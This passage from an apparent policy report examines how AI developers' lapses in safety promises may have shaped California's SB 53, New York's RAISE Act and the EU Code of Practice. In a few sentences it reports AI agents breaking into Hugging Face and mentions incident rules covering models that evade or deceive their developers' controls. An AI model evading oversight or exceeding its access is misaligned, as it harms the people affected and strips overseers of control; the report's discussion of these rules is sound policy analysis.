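The ban on false statements could apply to a company that falsely claims to have followed its framework. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. xAI's claim that the threshold did not cover a coding model would probably qualify if the threshold's wording allowed that reading. A company that claimed to have run a test it never ran could not use that defense.

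One word in SB 53's whistleblower clauses weakly suggests that the drafters may have had OpenAI in mind. California's general law, as the committee summarised it, bars employers from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to stop employees from reporting violations to the authorities. SB 53 uses almost the same wording but adds "contract". OpenAI had used contracts to restrain departing staff, and the terms had become public before Wiener introduced the bill, so the addition fits both OpenAI's conduct and the timing. But a careful drafter might have added the word anyway, and the clause overlaps only partly with OpenAI's terms.

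### What legislators removed and what they added

In July, the committee's staff called SB 53 "light-touch". By September, they were calling it "very light-touch" and listed a dozen ways legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". These changes removed some of the clauses that best matched the known lapses.

| July amendments | Final act |
|---|---|
| Yearly outside audits from 2030 | No audits |
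| The developer states its danger thresholds | The developer describes how it approaches defining and assessing them |
| The report gives the time and extent of outside testers' access before release, and any limits on what they may disclose | The report summarises the extent to which outside evaluators took part |
| The developer reports any theft of model weights | It must report a theft only if death or injury results |
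| The developer publishes its assessments of risks from internal use | It sends summaries to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection includes contractors who work on catastrophic risks | It covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| The developer must "write, implement" and publish its safety rules | It must also "comply with" them |

Auditors would have had to report whether a developer had substantially followed its own rules, and to identify any passage too unclear for anyone to tell. The phrase "may utilize" in xAI's framework is an obvious candidate. The public would have learned less than the auditors reported, because the Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary and published the results without company names. But a state official would have known which frameworks were too vague to enforce. The final act does not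 assign anyone to check this.

The change to the rules on outside testers bears directly on Google's conduct. British parliamentarians had complained in a letter on 29 August that Google would not say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and when. The July text would have required developers to disclose when an outside tester had access to a model before release, at least if the tester worked under contract, a condition that might have excluded a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The final text, a week after the letter, dropped the timing requirement. A phrase as uninformative as Google's "third party external testers" might now come close to satisfying the law.

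Legislators also weakened the clause on thresholds that they had taken from Google's and OpenAI's cards. The July amendments would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of the developer's danger thresholds, but legislators removed that requirement. A developer must still summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases the model, so the public may learn then that the model crossed a threshold.

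The new rule on stolen weights is similarly loose. Protecting weights was one of the White House promises for which Wang and colleagues had found the least public evidence. The July text would have required developers to report every successful theft of a covered model's weights to the state. The final text requires an incident report under this heading only once someone is hurt, even if the stolen model is the developer's most capable.

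The change for internal models is weaker evidence about the influence of lapses, because the episodes that campaigners cited in 2025 mostly concerned products already in public use. The loss of protection for contractors matters more, because outside red-teamers and auditors could be the first to discover that a company had shortened a test or ignored its result. The committee's staff noted that the special whistleblower rules would no longer cover them.

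Despite these losses, the bill gained the phrase "comply with". The July version required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The final text adds compliance as a separate duty, and the penalty clause lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a ground for a fine. Of all the changes, this one best supports the view that lapses shaped the law, because it addresses companies that publish good rules and then ignore them, and legislators made it in the same weeks that xAI provided an example.

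Even here, the case for influence is weak. The sponsors had described the earlier text as requiring companies to "follow" their protocols, so they apparently thought "implement" already meant "follow". The new wording may only have made the duty explicit. It may also have been meant to compensate for the loss of the audits, or to address the expert group's hypothetical about a company that ignores its policy. Grok Code Fast 1 came out little more than a week before the final amendments, so campaigners had very little time to bring it to the drafters' attention.

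Legislators appear to have dropped the audit requirement before the final rewrite. In the Digital Democracy summaries, it is already missing from a version that still uses the older term for safety frameworks. If the finding about inadequate reporting did enter with the new term, legislators removed the audits before declaring that developers' own reporting was not good enough. They responded to the poor reporting by making reporting compulsory, and they accepted that it would not be independently verified.

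Lapses may have helped keep the new transparency report in the bill. Industry groups had asked legislators to drop it, but they kept a duty to publish it by the day of release. A record of late and missing model cards would have made that duty easier to defend in private negotiations. The official papers don't make this argument, but they explain concessions in only a few words and rarely give reasons for keeping a clause.

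### A model card published three weeks late

The maximum fine for a late model card went up, even though the overall maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The lower overall maximum therefore doesn't show that legislators became more lenient with companies that break their commitments.

Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 March but doesn't publish its model card until 22 March. It tested the model properly, nobody was hurt, and it had never violated the act before. Under both versions, the violation begins on 1 March because the model came out without the card.

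Under the July amendments, the fine would have depended on whether the developer knew it was breaking the rule. For an honest oversight, the Attorney General would first have had to notify the company, which would then have had 30 days to cure the violation. Even if the notice had arrived on 2 March, the company would have had until 1 April. Publishing the card on 22 March would have avoided any fine, because the July text accepted a document published after the legal deadline as a cure.

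If the developer had knowingly released the model without its card, it would have had no right to cure the violation and could have faced a fine of up to $100,000. The higher fines applied only to knowing violations that also created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and the $10 million maximum required a second such violation. A missing document seldom creates such a risk by itself.

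Under the final act, the same developer could face a fine of up to $1 million whether or not it knew about the deadline, and publishing the card on 22 March would not cancel the violation. The fine depends on severity, so it should be far below the maximum for a harmless three-week delay. The Attorney General, who alone can sue, might also decide the case is not worth bringing.

| Type of violation | Maximum fine in July | Maximum fine in the final act |
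|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and harmless, first time | Nothing if cured in 30 days, otherwise $10,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing and harmless, repeated | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing but harmless | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

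The maximum penalty fell only for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. It rose at least tenfold for most of the conduct that campaigners complained about in 2025.

Under the final act, Google's delay might have counted as longer than 22 days. The act penalises a failure to publish a "compliant" document, and a large developer's document must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. Google's first card did not mention outside testing. If outsiders had tested the model by then, the card would have been incomplete until Google added a brief reference to them on 28 April, 34 days after release.

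The one-million-dollar fine is still at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a developer might willingly pay it to release a model three weeks before a rival. The law deters lateness mainly if companies also fear a public lawsuit.

The stricter treatment of late documents is not good evidence that the lapses shaped SB 53, because legislators did not present it as a response to such lapses. The committee's staff listed the new penalty among the concessions to opponents and called it "much more lenient" than the one in SB 1047. Legislators most likely wanted a simpler clause with a lower headline figure, and raised the maximum fine for ordinary lateness as a side effect.

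## New York: whether the lapses shaped the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores tied New York's bill to the companies' promises within hours of its passage. "Developers promised to keep us safe; this bipartisan bill ensures they keep that promise," he posted early on 13 June 2025 (reprinted in O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo*, 2025). He did not say that anyone had broken the promise, and he overstated what the bill would do. At the White House, companies had promised to publish a report on every significant new model. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators had just passed did not require such reports. Developers would have had to keep records of their safety tests but not publish them, so Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have violated it.

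New York added that duty nine months later, when it replaced most of the act with wording from California. That wording also included several of the clauses that best match the lapses of 2025.

### What the sponsors argued from

Bores had described the bill in similar terms in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, saying it largely sought to replicate what companies had promised during the Biden administration and at Seoul, such as safety plans and red-teaming. Supporters of SB 53 also argued for codifying companies' promises.

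State Senator Andrew Gounardes argued that the state needed a law by pointing to how people had misused AI models and what the models might soon be able to do. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, his office cited the use of American models for surveillance in China, for scams run from Cambodia and by a "global cybercrime network". It also quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices to reproduce a known biological threat. California's expert group quoted the same warning five days later. These examples support safeguards in general more than a requirement that developers keep their promises, because a scammer can misuse a model even if its developer has kept every promise.

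The sponsors made their clearest use of the companies' conduct on 21 August, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had agreed to follow the European Union's Code of Practice. Opponents had told the sponsors that such safeguards were bad for business or impossible to follow. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Bores and Gounardes (2025) replied that the signatures made clear "that was always a lie". They named no lapse. Their argument depended on the companies looking able to comply, and a list of missed deadlines would have weakened it.

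The argument shows fairly well that the work is feasible, since a company that expects to do it for Europe cannot easily call it impossible in New York. It is weaker evidence that companies are willing to do it. The sponsors called the decision voluntary, but the European duties had applied since 2 August whether or not a company signed.

OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion ten days earlier, when Lehane asked California to accept a signature on the Code in place of state requirements. The sponsors could have cited xAI's record after Seoul in response, but that would have been awkward in a release where they presented signatures as good news.

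After Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors switched to California as a nearer example. In New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* (2025), they called safeguards "both necessary and possible". Gounardes was harsher on the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, saying in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that "big tech oligarchs" think it is fine to put profits ahead of safety. Like Wiener's remark about capitalism, this is a claim about motives. The sponsors again named no company that had broken a promise. A legislator may have named one in debate in June, but the bill that passed had no findings section in which to record it.

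### Three versions of the act

Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 27 March 2025, and the Senate and Assembly passed an amended version on 12 June. Hochul signed that version on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. She signed the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as a chapter amendment on 27 March 2026.

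| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Implement and publish | Implement and publish | Implement, comply with and publish |
| Public report on each new model | No | No | Yes, by the day of release |
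| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |
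| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of computing costs | $30 million | $3 million |

The first version set the maximum fine at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or 15% for a later violation. A company that had spent $1 billion could have been fined $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The June version replaced the percentages with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts that a developer with $200 million in spending would have faced before. The change therefore raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more, presumably including the best-known companies.

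The maximum fines in the final law are a tenth of those the legislature passed in June. In December the sponsors said that the law "increases fines" for repeat violations to $3 million, which is true compared with California's maximum of $1 million but not with the June bill.

The final version also dropped the attorney general's power to ask a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release. Both 2025 versions included that power, but the final penalty clause provides only for fines.

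### The ban on risky releases

The ban on risky releases was the part of the 2025 versions most closely linked to a promise by companies. At Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The RAISE Act would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes a model committed on its own. A court would have decided what was unreasonable, so a company could not have avoided the ban by changing its thresholds.

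The ban made no exception for what rivals do, so it would have limited OpenAI's use of the clause on rivals in its revised framework. OpenAI might still have argued that its model did not "create" a risk that the rival's model already posed.

But Gounardes had put the ban in the March text, three weeks before OpenAI published its new framework, so it was not a response to that revision. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban in 2024. Legislators dropped the ban from the final version of the RAISE Act, although it was the clause they had most reason to keep if they were worried about companies loosening their own rules.

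### What changed after the spring's lapses

Gounardes introduced the bill two days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the first version can hardly be a response to the model's missing model card. The June version could have been, since legislators amended the bill on 3 and 9 June, according to Plural Policy's bill record, *S 6953* (2025). By then Google had published its card late, OpenAI had revised its framework and declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, and xAI had missed its own deadline of 10 May.

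Most of the June amendments weakened the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the bill lost two of its four original key requirements, keeping the safety plan and the incident reports. The amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protections, along with a less conspicuous rule that a developer must write its safety plan specifically enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. xAI's August 2025 framework, which lists thresholds the company "may utilize", is the kind of document that would have violated this rule.

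One June change made the bill stricter and would have required developers' tests to also cover whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user. Meta had admitted the year before that it did not test specifically for self-replication, a related danger, but nothing in the bill links the change to that admission.

On 16 July, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended adding audits to SB 53 and cited New York's bill as one that required them. They were describing the March version, but the New York legislature had passed the bill without audits five weeks earlier. CSIS correctly writes that the audit requirement met "fierce opposition" and disappeared from the signed text, but it places the removal later than it happened.

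O'Donnell Solutions made a similar mistake in its June newsletter, telling readers that the bill protected whistleblowers. People evidently kept describing the bill as it stood before legislators weakened it. In California's case, the error helped justify a clause that the state itself dropped two months later.

The audits cut from the RAISE Act would have been stricter than those California had planned. In New York, a large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year, starting when the law took effect or 90 days after the developer first qualified as large, whichever was later. California's audits would not have started until 2030. The New York bill would also have made the developer publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, including any instances of noncompliance, so readers could have learned which company had ignored which rule. California planned to publish only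 anonymous summaries.

### A criticism copied from California

The three versions contain only one criticism of developers' record. In the findings of the 2026 amendment, the legislature declares that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. California's legislature had used the same words in SB 53, except that it wrote "reporting" instead of "information".

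New York's legislators endorsed the sentence by adopting it, since they could have left it out. But it is weak evidence of their motives, because they adopted it along with most of the rest of SB 53, nine months after passing a bill that contained no findings. Like the Californian original, it names no company or episode.

New York took the duty to "comply with" one's own framework from the same existing law. The 2025 versions had only required a developer to "implement" its safety plan, but under the final text a large developer can clearly be fined for failing to comply with its framework. Legislators had the example of Grok Code Fast 1 by then, but it may have played no part, since the clause was borrowed.

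New York's wording differs from California's on one point relevant to xAI's earlier lapse. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" defining its danger thresholds, while the RAISE Act requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" defining them. A draft that gives a threshold as "X%", as xAI's did in February 2025, would be harder to defend in New York. The sponsors listed the requirement of detail among their improvements on California's law. xAI's lapse probably had no influence on that requirement, because the sponsors' bill had asked for a detailed account of testing since March, and California had asked for "specific detail" in July before opponents had the phrase softened.

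New York left SB 53's whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, although the first version of its own bill had included such protections. That version would have stopped large developers from silencing or punishing employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the company or the attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. OpenAI's exit agreements and the accounts of its rushed tests were both public by then, so legislators could have used the clause to respond to them. They removed it in June 2025 and did not restore it when they later drew on SB 53.

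The definition of an incident narrowed as well. Under the June text, a developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own, or a theft of model weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have met that test. Under the final text, theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

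### The agreement with Hochul

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025, six months after passing it. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, which gave Hochul a finished law to copy. Before she signed the bill, President Trump also issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. According to CSIS, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal money for states with "onerous" ones. A governor might reasonably have preferred matching California to defending a harsher law alone.

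Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, objecting that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection had some merit. The June text required "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" in the safety plan, and a developer could not have known in advance how a court would interpret those words. The final version removes much of this uncertainty by letting each company write its own standards. That makes the law easier to comply with, but it also removes the only standard that companies could not set for themselves.

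The memorandum's objection is to how the bill was drafted, and accounts of the negotiation also explain the result without mentioning developers' safety record. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. The sponsors, who wanted stronger rules, complained that lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions to kill the bill or water it down. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes a late deal that replaced much of New York's text with California's but kept several of the original provisions.

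CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills on frontier AI have failed and those that mirror what the industry already does have become law. That pattern would explain what happened to the RAISE Act at least as well as any view legislators held about broken promises. A record of lapses could have helped the sponsors, in private, to keep a clause or two. The 72-hour deadline did survive, but it had been in the bill since March 2025 and concerns incidents, which the companies' best-known lapses did not involve.

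Hochul signed the June text as it stood, although her signature depended on the agreed changes, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the amendment 58 to 1 in January and the Assembly followed in March. The June text was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. On a literal reading, it was in force, with its ban and its $30 million maximum fine, for the eight days before Hochul signed the amendment and moved the date to 2027.

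### What applies from 1 January 2027

Under the amendment adopted by the New York State Senate and the Assembly, a large frontier developer will have to:

- write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it every year;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
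- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- file a statement every two years that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the new office's costs.

Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold will have to report incidents and publish a basic description of each new model. Only large developers face the fines of $1 million and $3 million. The law exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research.

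A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement, so the requirement works as a kind of registration. The penalty for not filing is small, at $1,000 a day plus whatever the company owes towards the office's costs. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, although it would also be missing from the list of registered developers that the office must publish.

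The new office may matter more than the fines. It can make rules to carry out the act and can consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. California's law gives its authorities no comparable general power over what developers must publish. New York's office could, for example, require developers to name their outside testers and say when each got access to a model. The British parliamentarians had asked Google for this information, and California's legislators removed a requirement to disclose it from SB 53. From 2028, New York's office must also report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the law.

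## European Union: whether the lapses shaped the rules for general-purpose AI

The lapses of 2024 and 2025 cannot explain the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, because European negotiators agreed on those duties on 8 December 2023. The White House commitments were then less than five months old, and the Seoul commitments did not yet exist. Lapses could have influenced only the Code of Practice, which experts drafted between late 2024 and July 2025, and the European Commission's use of its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026.

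### Duties older than the promises

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that a company that made a model for others to build on only had to cooperate with them. The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position several times. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency excluded general-purpose AI, and in 2022 the French presidency extended some of the high-risk rules to it. Under the position the Council adopted in December 2022, a developer could still have avoided regulation by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

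The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023. Its version set requirements for how developers design, test and analyse "foundation models", the name then used for models that many different products can share. The arrival of ChatGPT explains this change better than broken White House promises do. ChatGPT had gained over 100 million users by January 2023, and Parliament, which was moving more slowly than the Council, had time to take that into account. Broken White House promises cannot have been the reason, because the first seven companies made their promises five weeks after Parliament adopted its version.

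According to Kutterer, the December agreement combined the substance of Parliament's text with the Council's structure and added elements of the EU's two recent laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. It also created a category called systemic risk for dangers specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

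| Article | Applies to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| 55 | Models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
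| 101 | Both | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 53 requires developers to publish only a summary of training content. They must put test results in their technical documentation, which they must provide to the AI Office "upon request", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. Google's three-week delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore not have violated this article. Legislators worried about missing model cards would very likely have required developers to make test results public.

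### The dispute over self-regulation

Three weeks before the agreement, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties for foundation models out of the Act. They circulated an informal discussion document on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In it, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". It would have worked in four steps:

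1. Developers would publish a model card for each foundation model, covering matters such as its size, intended use and limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming.
2. A governance body could help to write guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies could report a developer's infringements to it, and the authority would make suspected violations public where transparency required it.
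3. No developer would face sanctions at first.
4. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, a system of sanctions "could" follow, after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

Under this plan, legislators would have had to collect examples of lapses before they could fine anyone, and a mistake that a company corrected in time would not have counted. Google's delay might have been excluded for that reason, because Google did publish a model card.

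But the plan, though weak on enforcement, was fairly broad on disclosure and would have covered some of the later lapses better than the Act does. It called for a card for "each foundation model", with no exception for models behind the frontier, so OpenAI could not have justified not reporting on GPT-4.1 by pointing to its own stronger models.

The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. This is partly true, since the same model is more dangerous in a hospital than in a video game. They also opposed a two-tier system with extra duties for some models. Industry had made similar arguments. Google (2023) had warned in October against "hasty and substantive changes" and against tiers whose thresholds might be poor measures of risk. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the main German and French business associations, BDI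 and MEDEF, came out against the two-tier approach the day before the three governments did. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes the governments' position to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

Parliament's negotiators reacted badly. One official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Axel Voss, a German member, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act" (Fortune, 2023). If the companies were going to do these things anyway, the governments had little reason to object to a law requiring them. Wiener later made much the same argument in California.

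Outside Parliament, most critics based their arguments on incentives. In the open letter *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (AI4People Institute, 2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-signatories wrote that companies left to regulate themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety". They added that companies that "gamble" by investing little in codes gain at the expense of those that comply. They also predicted "a confusing patchwork of standards" if each company wrote its own rules. OpenAI later complained of a patchwork too, but did so to be excused from California's requirements.

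Some critics also cited past conduct, mostly by social media companies. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, noted that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. This was the best precedent of a company abandoning a voluntary commitment that opponents of self-regulation had in 2023, but it is limited evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would do the same. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) drew a broader lesson from a decade of regulating social networks after the fact. It also cited a paper by a former OpenAI board member that counted some spending on openness among "reducible costs", though one academic's classification of costs is weak evidence of what a whole industry will do.

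An opinion article in Euronews (2023) came closest to accusing AI companies. It quoted the magazine editor Neil Clarke, who had told the US Federal Trade Commission that the industry's "actions to date" showed it could not be trusted to regulate itself. He was complaining about current practices, and the passage mentions no promise that a company had broken.

The most prominent AI example was the crisis at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman the day before the three governments circulated their paper. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the crisis "shows us that we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", according to Reuters' *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said the crisis underlined the need for regulation, citing a lack of transparency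 and dependence on a few influential companies. Gary Marcus wrote that companies whose "own internal governance can be deeply conflicted" could not really be trusted to regulate themselves.

In these statements, people with a say in the law clearly cited a company's conduct to support it. But OpenAI had broken no public promise by dismissing its chief executive. Benifei's point was that a promise may last only as long as the person who made it stays in charge, which would justify binding rules even for companies with a perfect record. The crisis also cannot have produced the duties, because Parliament had adopted its version of them five months earlier. At most, it helped Parliament defend them in the last three weeks of negotiation.

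The critics also overstated their case in places. The three governments' plan made model cards mandatory and provided for a body that could check them, although no developer would have faced a fine at first. Yet the Future of Life Institute said the governments would exempt foundation models from regulation "entirely", and the article on Verfassungsblog said the plan meant little more than declaring lofty principles, with no external check.

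The final agreement gave Parliament the binding duties and the two tiers, and kept a version of the governments' codes as the Code of Practice. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. On 15 November, Benifei had mentioned a similar way out of the deadlock, which was to move the rules for foundation models from the text of the law to later acts. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he said. Parliament kept the duties themselves in the law, but much of their detail went to the Code.

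### What changed in the Code after the spring's lapses

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code of Practice. They produced a first draft in November 2024, a third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro two weeks after the third draft, OpenAI loosened its framework in April, and xAI missed its own deadline in May. If the drafters had been responding to these episodes, the final text should have been stricter than the third draft on the issues involved.

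The final Code of Practice is mostly not a response to the lapses. The third draft already included requirements to adopt a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each model, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents. All four remained in the final Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The drafters reduced that part of the Code from sixteen commitments to ten, mostly by merging them.

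**Publication of frameworks.** Under the third draft, signatories would publish information about systemic risks only where this was necessary for assessing and reducing them. The final chapter keeps this condition and specifies summaries of the framework and of the reports on each model, without sensitive commercial information. A company could argue that publication is unnecessary in its case. California's SB 53 has no such condition, so on this point the law, though often called light-touch, gives the public more information than the European Code does. Signatories to the Code do have to give the AI Office the framework itself.

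A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The final text allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. In 2025, Google published a model card 22 days, or 16 business days, after release. If its report to the AI Office had been equally late, Google would have missed the deadline by one business day even with the full extension. If the drafters had Google in mind, they could have allowed a shorter delay or none.

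Outside evaluation had its own commitment in the third draft. In the final chapter it is in an appendix, which still binds signatories. Outside evaluators must test a model unless it is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This is much stronger than the final American laws, which only require a large developer to describe how far outsiders took part. Under this requirement, the AI Office could have pressed Google to say who had tested its model, a question the company left unanswered in April 2025. But the requirement predates Google's release of the model.

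The final deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights can count as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, while California and New York require companies to report a theft only if it results in death or injury.

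The Code closely fits one other lapse. On 20 February 2025, three weeks before the third draft of the Code, xAI published a draft framework that gave a threshold as "X%". That would not meet the Code's requirement for measurable levels of risk. The experts may have seen xAI's draft, but they did not need it to write this requirement, because the Seoul commitments had already called for thresholds and several companies had published them.

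Protection against retaliation for employees who raise concerns is again less prominent in the final text than in the draft. The third draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment, and the final chapter includes it in a measure on companies' risk culture. OpenAI's exit agreements had been public for a year when the final text appeared.

The Code does not mention any company or specific broken promise. Some of its drafters, including Bommasani, knew the companies' record well, but they could have drawn on the promises as easily as on the lapses. The British parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most detailed public complaint by legislators, came from outside the EU, seven weeks after the final text.

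### Objections and signatures

The companies that objected to the Code in July 2025 did not discuss their safety records. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the European rules could slow model releases and expose trade secrets. xAI accepted the Safety and Security chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which it considered harmful to innovation.

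*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. It refers to xAI as X, the name of its sister company. Meta, which refused to sign, must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, as must xAI for the two chapters it did not sign.

xAI's choice is odd at first sight, because it had the worst safety record of the year and signed only the part about safety. It may have seen little extra cost, since the Act would hold it to its safety duties in any case. It published its full framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after signing and 18 days after the European duties began to apply. Reporters and campaigners had been pressing xAI for months by then, so the law cannot take all the credit. But the order of events suggests that a legal duty may have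 helped to end a lapse, which is some support for the people who had asked for one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before anyone could be fined. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

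The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

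Supporters of binding laws in California had argued that companies would keep a promise once it became a legal duty with a penalty. In Europe the duty took effect a year before the penalty, and in that year more than 30 companies did not publish the required summaries. Some may have had an excuse, because models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, a legal duty alone evidently did not get the summaries published. It is too early to tell how much the fines will improve compliance.

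Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the AI Office headed them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, answering a simple request is voluntary. But general-purpose models have separate rules, and the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for failing to comply with a request for information or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider that ignores a request because of its heading could therefore be fined.

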